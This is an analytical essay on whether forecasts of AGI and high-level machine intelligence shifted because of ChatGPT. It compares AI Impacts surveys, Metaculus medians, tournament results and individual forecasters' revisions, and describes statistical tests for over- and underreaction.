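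The 2023 survey recruited from four publication venues in addition to the original two. Respondents who had published in the original two gave an HLMI date within about three months of the others' date. The FAOL dates differed by around six years, which is small compared with that milestone's 48-year shift between surveys.

The response rate to these surveys was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and the people who reply may be unusual. Grace and colleagues checked this using public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. People in Asia were also less likely than average to respond, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that a perfectly representative survey would therefore probably give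 a somewhat earlier date.

A bias that stays the same from year to year does little harm when the aim is to measure change. It would matter if ChatGPT had changed who replies, for example by attracting people who had just become excited about AI. AI Impacts limits this risk by offering $50 for taking part and describing the topic vaguely in the invitation. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. However, the share of people who finished the survey after starting it rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. It's hard to see how that could produce a 13-year shift, but it is an unplanned difference between the samples.

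A panel avoids most of these problems, but people drop out, and those who remain may stick to their old answers to seem consistent. Being questioned twice also gives them a reason to think harder. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) published new AGI forecasts in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, from nearly the same members as its previous round. The earlier round had given AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, and the new figures were somewhat higher. The group attributed the increase partly to having had more time to think, so a change in the same people's forecasts after ChatGPT needn't be a reaction to it.

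The best panel for this question would have surveyed the same people in mid-2022 and again in 2023. AI Impacts did the first half of this in 2022, when it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had seen before. Newer projects such as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys experts every month, are more ambitious, but they started too late to cover the release of ChatGPT.

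The evidence can also change while a survey is open. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 and included questions about METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. On 8 May, towards the end of the survey, METR added a new model to its results. The 2022 AI Impacts survey had a similar problem. Google published its surprising MATH result in the survey's third week, so our pre-ChatGPT baseline includes answers from both before and after that result.

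### A checklist

Before treating the difference between two forecasts as a change of opinion:

- Compare the same statistic, such as a median with a median, for the same person or group.
- Read both definitions and both question formats. If the newer milestone is harder, an earlier date still means something, but a later one may not.
- Let the older forecast drift to the date of the newer one, using its 10% date if there is one. Otherwise, give the change in dates and the change in horizons as a rough range.
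- Recalculate both results from the raw answers with one pooling method, and try a second method to see whether the change survives.
- Find out who was eligible each time and who replied. If there is no panel, compare a group that was eligible for both surveys, such as authors at the same conferences.
- Note the days on which people answered, and what they could have read by then.

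## What AI researchers said before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, mid-2022, October 2023 and late 2024. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys, so they are an unusually good record of what researchers thought before and after its release. Grace, who leads the project, published the first 2022 results on 4 August, the day after that survey closed. Apart from a later one-year correction, the baseline was therefore public before anyone could adjust it to support a claim about ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues also registered their 2023 analysis plan in advance.

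Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is called full automation of labor (FAOL).

| | 2016 | June–August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
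| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

### Before ChatGPT

The median date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. In the 2019 survey of 524 researchers by Zhang and colleagues, the fresh sample gave a median of 2060, though for a slightly easier milestone.

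The scaling laws, GPT-3 and Chinchilla all appeared between the 2019 and 2022 surveys, yet the median forecast was 2060 in both. Researchers had probably still come to expect HLMI somewhat sooner, because the median hadn't moved later even though three years had passed without HLMI and the 2022 definition was stricter. But the results that the trend view relies on changed the field's forecasts only slightly. This counts against the trend view as a description of what most researchers did, although the view could still be right about what they should have done.

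Zhang's team surveyed the same 49 people in 2016 and 2019, which gives a rough idea of how much researchers' forecasts change without an event like ChatGPT. Their median date was 14 years later in the second survey, possibly by chance, so a 13-year shift in a group that small would tell us very little. But the HLMI samples of 2022 and 2023 were roughly nine and 35 times as large.

Forecasts of FAOL were less steady. The median moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, and the six years between the surveys account for only about five years of that shift. Either researchers had become more doubtful about automating whole occupations, or the small samples produced odd results. If the 2022 median was late partly by chance, the next survey's median would probably have been earlier even without ChatGPT. The 2023 median is 48 years earlier than the 2022 median but 22 years earlier than the 2016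 median.

The 10% date for FAOL shows this even more clearly. Researchers put it at 2036 when asked in 2016, at 2050 in 2022, and at 2037 in 2023. In 2023 they thought early automation of all jobs was much more likely than they had a year before, but their date was nearly the same as in 2016. Counted in years from when they were asked, it was about six years closer than in 2016.

### The drop in 2023

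Grace and colleagues calculated the 12.5-year fall in the average wait for HLMI using Yuen's test, a significance test that compares averages after dropping the most extreme answers. They applied it to the respondents who had named a number of years, not to those who had given probabilities for fixed years. For FAOL, the average wait fell by 37.5 years, with a confidence interval from 13 to 62 years.

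If the two groups of researchers had held the same views, a gap at least as large as the one for HLMI would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries (p = 0.0001), and one at least as large as the FAOL gap about once in 190 (p = 0.0052). Chance differences in who replied are therefore not a serious explanation for the HLMI result, and are a fairly poor one for FAOL.

The test measures how long people expected to wait rather than the date they expected. About 1.2 years passed between the surveys, so a researcher whose expected date stayed the same would have reported a wait 1.2 years shorter. Subtracting those 1.2 years leaves a shift of about 11 years in the HLMI date, with an interval of roughly 6 to 16 years. The subtraction matters little for HLMI, but it matters a great deal for tasks that researchers expected within a few years.

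### Near and distant milestones

In years, the changes look lopsided. The 10% date for HLMI moved by two years and the 50% date for FAOL by 48, as if researchers had kept their heads about the near future and lost them about the distant one. As a share of the remaining wait, the changes are much more alike:

| | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 7 years | 4 years | 43% |
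| 50% chance of HLMI | 38 years | 24 years | 37% |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 28 years | 14 years | 50% |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 142 years | 93 years | 35% |

The first row is very rough, because rounding to whole years could put the true reduction anywhere between about 30% and just over 50%.

Researchers would produce this pattern if they decided that AI was advancing about 60% faster than they had thought, because they would then expect every milestone in 37% less time, whether it was near or distant. But they may also just cut longer forecasts by larger round numbers, saying 30 years instead of 50 and 100 instead of 150, without any particular speed in mind.

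The pattern counts against one version of the vivid-result view. In the experiments on extrapolation, people overreacted proportionally more the further ahead they forecast. In 2022, researchers expected FAOL to take almost four times as long as HLMI, yet they later shortened both waits by about the same proportion. They may still have overreacted, but not in the way people did in those experiments.

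The forecasts for the 32 specific tasks roughly fit the pattern too. Their dates moved earlier by an average of 1.0 year, and 1.2 years had passed, so the expected wait fell by 2.2 years. That is a 37% cut for a task six years away and a 22% cut for one ten years away. In 2023, respondents gave most of the tasks at least an even chance within ten years.

### Which tasks and jobs moved

If ChatGPT's fluency had made all of AI seem closer, the dates for folding laundry and assembling LEGO should have moved along with those for writing. If researchers had learned something specific about language models, the tasks involving language should have moved most. The appendices of Grace and colleagues make it possible to check, because they report Yuen's test for every task and job. A selection:

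| Milestone | Fall in expected wait, 2022 to 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The job of AI researcher | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Writing a *New York Times* bestseller | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| The job of surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Answering factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Beating the fastest runners over 5 km with a robot | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
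| The job of retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Writing a good school history essay | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.7 |
| Folding laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Proving publishable theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| The job of truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Assembling any LEGO set | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |
| Working out the physics of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

Twelve of the 32 tasks are mainly about language or speech. The average wait for those twelve fell by 2.6 years, more than twice the time that had passed. The average wait for the other twenty fell by 1.0 year, so on average their dates did not get earlier. Moving the one programming task into the language group makes almost no difference.

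The results for individual tasks are much less reliable. Only about 250 people answered for each task in 2023, half of them in the version of the question used for these tests, and the 2022 survey was about a quarter of the size. The wait fell by a statistically significant amount for seven tasks, five of them language tasks, when chance alone would produce one or two significant results. But the bestseller is the only task whose whole interval lies above 1.2 years, so it is the only one for which the test by itself shows an earlier date and not just a shorter wait.

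This is some of the better evidence for the learning view, because researchers changed their dates mostly for the kind of task that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown to be easier than expected. The one clear exception is the robot runner, whose date moved earlier even though running is not something a chatbot does. Grace and colleagues also report earlier dates for all four jobs in their combined forecasts, but among people who named a number of years, the expected wait for automated truck driving did not get shorter.

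The history essay is harder to explain. By October 2023, GPT-4 could write one, at least by some judges' standards. Yet the expected wait had fallen by only about as much time as had passed, so the forecast date was roughly unchanged. If researchers had all been very impressed by what chatbots could do, or had looked it up, they should have put this task at or very near the present. Some may have set a higher standard for a good essay, or worried about the requirement to get past plagiarism detectors. Others probably hadn't thought about it, since each person answered questions about four assorted tasks in a survey that took a median of 16 minutes.

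Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates and three had earlier ones. Some of the later dates are compatible with shrinking timelines, because respondents estimated how many years away each task was and so could not give a date before 2023. Someone who in 2016 had expected a task by 2021 had to name a later year if asked again, however impressed they were by recent progress. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks on the list, even if AI had already done them. The dates for tasks further off could have moved either way. Progress in games and robotics had been slower than researchers expected in 2016, which probably explains some of the other later dates.

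### Why "every task" moved more than most tasks

It seems strange that the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier if the dates for most non-language tasks didn't change. HLMI requires machines that can do every task, including folding laundry, so its date can't be earlier than the date for any single task.

However, researchers expect work other than laundry to be automated last. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. In 2023, the largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. A chatbot that can write code gives people who expect programmers and scientists to be automated last a strong reason to change their forecast for FAOL, but very little reason to change their forecast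 for LEGO. Respondents' expected wait until the job they had named would be automated was 32 years shorter than in 2022, though the interval for that reduction runs from about 5 to 59 years.

The job of AI researcher fits this account. Its date fell the most of the four jobs and was earlier than in 2016, while the dates for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople were all later than in 2016. Respondents work in AI research, so they had some basis for judging how much of it a language model could do.

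The same numbers are also consistent with the vivid-result view. Respondents can compare a forecast about laundry with existing laundry robots, but they have almost nothing to compare a forecast about HLMI with. Excitement would then have the most effect on the vaguest and most distant questions, which are the ones that moved furthest in years. Theorem-proving is also a problem for the learning view, because it is close to the sort of work that respondents thought would be automated last, yet the expected wait for it did not fall. But the interval on that result is seven years in either direction, so it is compatible with almost any explanation.

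The proportions slightly favour the learning view, because answers to the vague questions did not shift much more than answers to the specific ones, relative to how far away the forecast dates were. But the surveys did not ask people for their reasons, so this is only weak evidence.

### Opinions that barely changed

Most of the researchers' other answers in 2023 changed much less than we would expect if there had been a general mood of excitement or alarm, and some changed in the opposite direction.

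The surveys asked respondents whether progress in their own area of AI had been faster in the first or second half of the time they had worked in it. The share who said the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The share who said the first half was 10%, 18% and 17%. So respondents in 2023, after ChatGPT, were less likely to report a speed-up than those in 2016, whose HLMI date was 14 years later.

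These results are compatible because the question was about whether progress had sped up or slowed down, not by how much. A researcher who saw slightly faster progress in 2016 and one who saw much faster progress in 2023 would have given the same answer. The question also concerned researchers' own areas, and many of them work on subjects that have little to do with chatbots. The answers do suggest that the typical respondent had not recently seen progress in their own field speed up sharply. If faster progress led them to change their forecast date, it was mostly progress in other fields.

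Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they joined it, then extended that pace in a straight line. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years people gave for HLMI when asked directly and far below the 93 years for FAOL. A researcher in 2023 could therefore have arrived at roughly the new HLMI date from the pace of their own field, without giving ChatGPT any special weight. But an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before machines can do everything, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

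Researchers' fears did not grow either. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys. The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Both of the open letters warning about AI came out between those two surveys. If the letters had led researchers to forecast earlier dates by alarming them, these numbers should have risen too. Some researchers may have come to see advanced AI as both closer and less dangerous after using a fairly polite chatbot.

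On some questions, answers changed more before ChatGPT than after it. The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in mid-2022, and was 70% in 2023. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and stayed at 10% in 2023. The median answers about whether AI would suddenly accelerate technology were almost the same in all three surveys.

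Researchers also showed little sign of crowding around one fashionable date. The average forecast was more precise in 2023, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to converging opinion. Only 10% said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Their forecasts varied far more than that answer suggests, so many of them evidently did not know what their colleagues thought and would have found it hard to follow a consensus.

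### What else happened in those months

This evidence cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect. The researchers who answered in October 2023 had also seen the release of GPT-4, the two letters and the first serious moves towards regulating AI. Their answers can't show whether they changed their minds after ChatGPT, in December, or only after GPT-4, in March. A survey in February 2023 would have separated the two groups.

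There is no comparison group, since it would have been hard to find an AI researcher who hadn't heard of ChatGPT. But ChatGPT should have been less new to researchers who had been using large language models for years. The surveys record which area of AI each person has worked in longest, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the anonymised answers, so anyone could compare language researchers with the rest. If the language researchers' forecast dates moved just as much as everyone else's, ChatGPT's novelty would be a poor explanation for the change.

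AI Impacts also changed the sample in 2023 by adding four publication venues to the original two, but this had little effect on the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues compared the 58% of participants who had published at the original two venues with the 42% who had not. The groups' median dates were less than seven months apart for 35 of 38 milestones, including HLMI. Besides FAOL, the exceptions were outperforming professional testers on all Atari games, where the medians differed by 4.5 years, and telephone banking, where they differed by 1.3 years.

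AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, which is harder to rule out as a cause of the shorter forecasts. Wording and context have large effects on these forecasts, as the gap of about 70 years between HLMI and FAOL shows, so the change could have moved the answers somewhat. But it is unlikely to have shortened the waits for HLMI and FAOL by nearly the same proportion while leaving the wait for automated truck driving unchanged.

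### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again at the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and published the results in 2026. The title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 shift probably didn't reverse, because "sooner than we thought" would be an odd description if the median had moved back towards 2060. But the phrase would fit an HLMI date of 2045 as well as one of 2035, so it doesn't show whether researchers had kept their new dates or were still moving them earlier.

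One result from that survey suggests that many of them remained cautious after two years of increasingly capable chatbots. Todd reports that the median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, almost 30 years away. The 2023 respondents had also placed this later than HLMI, which means after 2047. In September 2026, less than two years after the later survey, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

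## Whether forecasts moved before or after the release

The surveys of AI researchers show that forecast dates moved between August 2022 and October 2023, but not when in those 14 months. Forecasting platforms can narrow down the timing because they keep a running median. If ChatGPT caused the change, a platform's median date for AGI should have been roughly steady until the release on 30 November 2022 and then moved earlier. If forecasters were reacting to older results, much of the movement should have come before the release.

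This test can go wrong in a few ways. Forecasters may react to a model before its release. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which closed a month before ChatGPT's release, one team gave "the rumored upcoming advances of GPT-4" as a reason for early dates, according to Hadshar. Forecasters may also react late, because a forecast on a platform stands until its owner changes it. Someone whom ChatGPT persuaded in December might not have logged in again until spring, after OpenAI had released GPT-4, which came 15 weeks after ChatGPT. And if dates were already falling in the autumn, a further fall in December needs a new explanation only if it was faster.

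*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses a design that avoids some of this. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open across ChatGPT's release, it compares the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The study tests whether people began to copy language models' forecasts and isn't about AGI, but the same window would suit forecasts of AGI dates well because it gives people two months to react and ends before GPT-4's release.

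### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, which people often confuse. The easier one, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires a single system that can pass a fairly ordinary Turing test, score 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to, match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or describe what it sees in the game.

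The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, requires a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must also have expert knowledge in various fields and be able to assemble a car from instructions. Metaculus used to call this question "Date of Artificial General Intelligence", but people have also quoted the easier question's median as the AGI date.

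The medians below come from accounts written at the time: the forum thread *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), the blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), Hadshar, The Decoder, and Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023).

| Date of reading | Median, weak AGI | Median, strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
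| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Around spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 |
| Soon after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

The weak-AGI date moved almost 17 years earlier in about a year, and 13 to 14 years of that shift came before July 2022. The strong-AGI date moved about 26 years earlier, with roughly 17 years of the shift coming before ChatGPT. The Decoder reported these shifts after GPT-4 came out and said recent advances, especially in language models, were probably the reason. That may be right, but most of the movement came before ChatGPT's release.

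There is also no sign of a jump in early December. The weak-AGI date moved 17 months earlier between 3 July and 9 December. If it moved at a constant rate, it would have reached about March 2028 by the end of October, which is consistent with the recorded date of 2028. The blogger who took the December reading wondered whether ChatGPT had moved the date and concluded, "If so, not by much." But that reading came only nine days after the release, so many forecasters may not have reacted yet.

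The period after ChatGPT's release looks more important if we measure the proportional change in the wait rather than the number of years the forecast date moved. In spring 2022 the median wait on the strong question was about 35 years. By the end of October it had halved to 17 or 18 years, and after GPT-4 it had halved again, to eight and a half. A forecaster would have produced much the same numbers by deciding twice, once before ChatGPT and once after, that AI was progressing twice as fast as they had thought. So about two-thirds of the drop in years came before ChatGPT, but only half of the proportional drop.

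It is hard to say how much of the second halving was due to ChatGPT, because Leong's reading of 24 March 2023 came ten days after GPT-4's release, when forecasters had seen both models.

### When the fall began

In the comments, one of Leong's readers plotted the strong-AGI forecasts over time and fitted a straight line, which fell by 5.5 years for every year that passed. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the plot looked more like an upside-down V, with dates drifting later throughout 2021 and then suddenly moving earlier. He put the turning point at about December 2021, which puzzled him because he couldn't remember anything pivotal happening then. Chinchilla and the other results he would have expected to matter came out in February 2022 or later.

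Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to date the turn to a particular month, since some forecasts from early 2022 gave later dates than some from late 2021. They also warned that the choice of model can predetermine the answer. Fitting two straight lines will produce a bend somewhere, but the points could equally show one large step in early 2022 followed by a slow, noisy decline. When the first commenter refitted the line using only forecasts from 2022 onwards, the slope tripled to 16 years per year, and the line implied that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023.

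In the weak-AGI readings, the median moved from 2047 to 2042 over the winter, then ten years earlier still within a few weeks in spring. It is therefore fair to date the shift to early 2022, but the data don't support a more precise date.

The plunge followed a run of impressive papers, including Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, and a burst of attention. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) relayed the news from Scott Alexander, whose blog is widely read. One participant in the April thread noticed that about 60 people had joined the question within a few days, and suggested that hype and panic might have brought them in. Another counted 354 forecasters, up from 284 a month earlier.

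That many newcomers could have moved the median substantially even if nobody else changed their forecast. Suppose all 70 gave dates before the old median. The new median is then the 177th of 354 dates, and the first 177 include 70 from newcomers and 107 from the original 284 forecasters. The new median is therefore the date by which 38% of the original forecasters, rather than half, had expected weak AGI. If their dates were widely spread, that could be several years earlier.

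So these forecasters may still have been reacting to a vivid result, but one other than ChatGPT. Earlier forecasts support that suspicion. The weak-AGI median fell from 2050 to 2032 in the months around GPT-3's release, then climbed back to 2047 by October 2021. As Branwen pointed out, the scaling trend continued throughout 2021, so forecasters who were following it had little reason to give later dates. One participant in the April thread wondered whether they had grown tired of waiting for GPT-4. But only about 20 people had answered the question in early 2020, so a few of them could have caused much of this swing.

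The 2022 fall was partly a response to evidence that someone would build a single system for the question's odd combination of tests, which had little to do with how close AGI was. In May DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. One forecaster on the weak question said he had doubted whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game-playing in one system. Gato mainly removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

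The medians are also inconsistent with each other. In March 2023, Metaculus users expected weak AGI in about two years and strong AGI in about ten, a gap of eight years. But one of Leong's readers found a third question on which users expected only 42.6 months (about 3.5 years) between weak AGI and superintelligence, even though superintelligence should come no earlier than strong AGI. Different people answer different questions, and few of them seem to check that their answers are consistent.

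A different kind of Metaculus question gives firmer evidence that the fall surprised people before ChatGPT. Tamay (2020), in *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect...*, asked Metaculus users to guess what date the top forecasters would give for AGI two years later. When the question closed in April 2022, the median guess of the 81 participants was May 2035. In July 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, the top forecasters actually said June 2030. The middle half of the combined guess ran from May 2031 to October 2040, according to Metaculus's page for the question, so the result was earlier than most participants had thought likely.

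### The 2022 tournament and its follow-up

XPT participants forecast the date of "advanced AI", a milestone harder than weak AGI but easier than strong AGI. It required a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. When forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On the same day, Metaculus users forecast strong AGI, the harder milestone, for 2040.

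The superforecasters knew about the recent results. Hadshar quotes teams that discussed GPT-3, Google's language model LaMDA, Gato and the image generator DALL-E 2. One team explained that a few of its members expected advanced AI within a decade because of the models of the previous year or two. Others pointed to some 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed. They were already arguing before ChatGPT's release about how much weight to give recent progress, as others later did over ChatGPT.

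The organisers also ran a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, which could have let them compare the same small group's forecasts before and after the release. The only question about transformative AI in both the tournament and the follow-up was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The tournament figures below include only people who later took the follow-up survey.

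| Group | Median in the tournament | Median in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI specialists | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The superforecasters' answer hardly changed in the second column and the experts' fell. Both should have risen if ChatGPT had shocked these people into expecting an AI-driven boom. But at most five of the 23 AI specialists in the follow-up had answered the question before, so the fall from 25% to 5% may not reflect anyone changing their mind. More than half of the second group of superforecasters were also new to the question.

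The follow-up also offered no rewards for accuracy and no discussion with teammates, and some people may have replied before ChatGPT came out. The answers suggest that respondents didn't think very hard. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the second period includes the first. The experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, with 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Errors this large could easily hide a real reaction to ChatGPT.

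The superforecasters' AGI forecasts are harder to compare because the two questions differed. Before ChatGPT, they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the follow-up, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that can fully and cheaply replace human labour, or transform the world just as deeply. They may have considered this a higher bar, so the lower figure may not mean that they had become much more sceptical.

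### Who changed their date, and why

Some forecasters published both a new date and their reasons.

| Forecaster | Earlier view | Later view | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | 2050, in 2020 | 2040, in August 2022 | Arguments about what AI would need |
| Matthew Barnett | Later than 2047, no year given | 2047, in December 2022 | Language models, including ChatGPT; several arguments |
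| Samotsvety | 32% within 20 years, in September 2022 | 50% by 2041, in January 2023 | More thought; using recent systems |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 30 to 50 years or more | 5 to 20 years, in May 2023 | GPT-4; an argument about digital learning |
| Yoshua Bengio | Decades or centuries | A few years to a few decades, in July 2023 | ChatGPT and similar systems |

Cotra's revision is the clearest case of a forecast that changed without ChatGPT. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared it in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* on 3 August 2022, almost four months before the release. Cotra's most important reason was that she now required less of transformative AI. She had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote scientist does, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon learn to do the rest. She had also underestimated,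 by a factor of almost ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Better-than-expected test scores were a less important reason.

Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her odds went from 15:85 to 35:65, so she treated what she had learned as about three times as likely if transformative AI would arrive by then as if it would not. Ana needed equally strong evidence to move her median 13 years earlier. But Cotra learned much of this by thinking longer about the problem, and part of the ten-year shift in her forecast came from using a milestone that is easier to reach.

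Barnett gave ChatGPT more credit in a comment under his post than in the post itself, calling it "a stronger update than almost anything else I have seen" from a language model. But he posted within two weeks of the release and wrote that his views had changed over "the last few months", which suggests that some of the change came before ChatGPT. He also now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years rather than 20, which could account for a large change in his forecast by itself. Another commenter wrote that ChatGPT had made him more worried about AI but had not changed his median, which was somewhere between 2032 and 2042.

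Samotsvety (2022) published its first forecast in September, and the group met again on 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. A straight line between its new figures for 2030 (31%) and 2050 (63%) gives about 50% by 2042, up from 32% in September. A change in the question may explain some of this sharp rise. The September forecast was for AI that could replace human labour or have an equally profound effect, while the January forecast was for AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a well-informed person, which may be much easier. The probability by 2100 rose only from 73% to 81%. Besides having had more time to think, Samotsvety cited "significant time interacting with state of the art systems", the new products people were building on them, and Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI. It did not name ChatGPT, though its members had surely used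 it.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He soon gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. GPT-4 impressed him, but he also argued that digital systems may learn better than brains do, partly because many copies can share what each one learns. Bengio is the only one of the five who pointed mainly to ChatGPT and systems like it. He told the US Senate that he had once thought AI as capable as people was decades or centuries away, but that it might arrive within years.

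### Whether to believe the reasons

People don't always know why they changed their minds, and they may prefer to cite an argument rather than a mood. Cotra was unusually open about this. She said that her numbers changed from day to day, that people around her often told her that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, and that she might be revising her old forecast too slowly because she didn't want to look foolish about it. One reader of her post said that people in her community give very different arguments about timelines and then name similar years, which would be unlikely if the arguments alone produced the dates. Barnett counted other people's revisions among his reasons.

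Publication dates are a useful check because forecasters can't revise them later to fit an explanation. The Metaculus forecast's drop in spring 2022 and Cotra's change to her forecast both came before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused either. The dates don't rule out ChatGPT as a cause for Barnett or Samotsvety, whatever reasons they gave.

People who followed AI forecasting closely also seem to have shortened their timelines first. Metaculus users, Lifland and Cotra all moved their forecasts earlier between spring and August 2022, while the typical AI researcher still said 2060 that summer. Some people inside the companies expected AGI soon even before that. By early 2020, half of OpenAI's staff were betting on AGI within 15 years, according to a *Technology Review* report that the blogger quotes. But people who change their minds are more likely to write a post about it, so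 this pattern partly reflects who published. There is also an exception in the XPT superforecasters, who had read about the same models and still said 2060.

Expertise in AI also does not predict who revised their forecasts early. Hinton and Bengio knew more about neural networks than almost anyone on Metaculus, yet they revised theirs in 2023. One of Leong's commenters defended people who waited, arguing that before the public could use these models, news about AGI sounded like the hype around cryptocurrency scams, and only direct access could show that GPT-4 worked and IBM's Watson did not. That defense is good for most people but weaker for Hinton, who worked at Google until spring 2023 and could presumably have tried its language models long before ChatGPT came out.

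## Whether forecasters moved too far

Forecasters may have changed their AGI dates too much or too little, whether they did so before ChatGPT or in 2023. We can't measure this directly, because nobody knows how large a revision the evidence justified. Economists have the same problem with forecasts of inflation and interest rates, and they have two tests that don't require knowing the justified revision. One checks whether people's revisions predict their later errors. The other compares how much a person's probabilities move up and down with how much more certain she becomes.

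### Do revisions predict errors?

If forecasters react to news by the right amount, their past revisions should not predict their next ones. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones, which suggests that the forecasters' first revisions were too small.

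Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a related test that uses outcomes. It fits a straight line through many pairs of revisions and errors:

error = a + b × revision

The revision is the new forecast minus the old one, and the error is the outcome minus the new forecast. If b is positive, people who raise their forecasts tend to end up too low, so they are underreacting. If b is negative, they tend to end up too high, so they are overreacting. If b is zero, their revisions don't predict their errors.

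In Steinhardt's contest, for example, forecasters raised their prediction for the June 2023 MATH score from 21% to 64.1%, and the result was 69.6%. They revised upward by about 43 points and were still 5.5 points too low, which suggests they underreacted slightly. A single pair of revision and error could easily be luck, so the test needs many pairs.

The signs work the same way for dates. The AI Impacts median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, a revision of −13 years. If HLMI arrives in 2040, the error will be −7 years and researchers will have moved too little. If it arrives in 2055, the error will be +8 years and they will have moved too far.

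In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues applied this test to 22 sets of professional forecasts of things like growth, unemployment and interest rates. Individual forecasters mostly overreacted, while the average forecast mostly underreacted.

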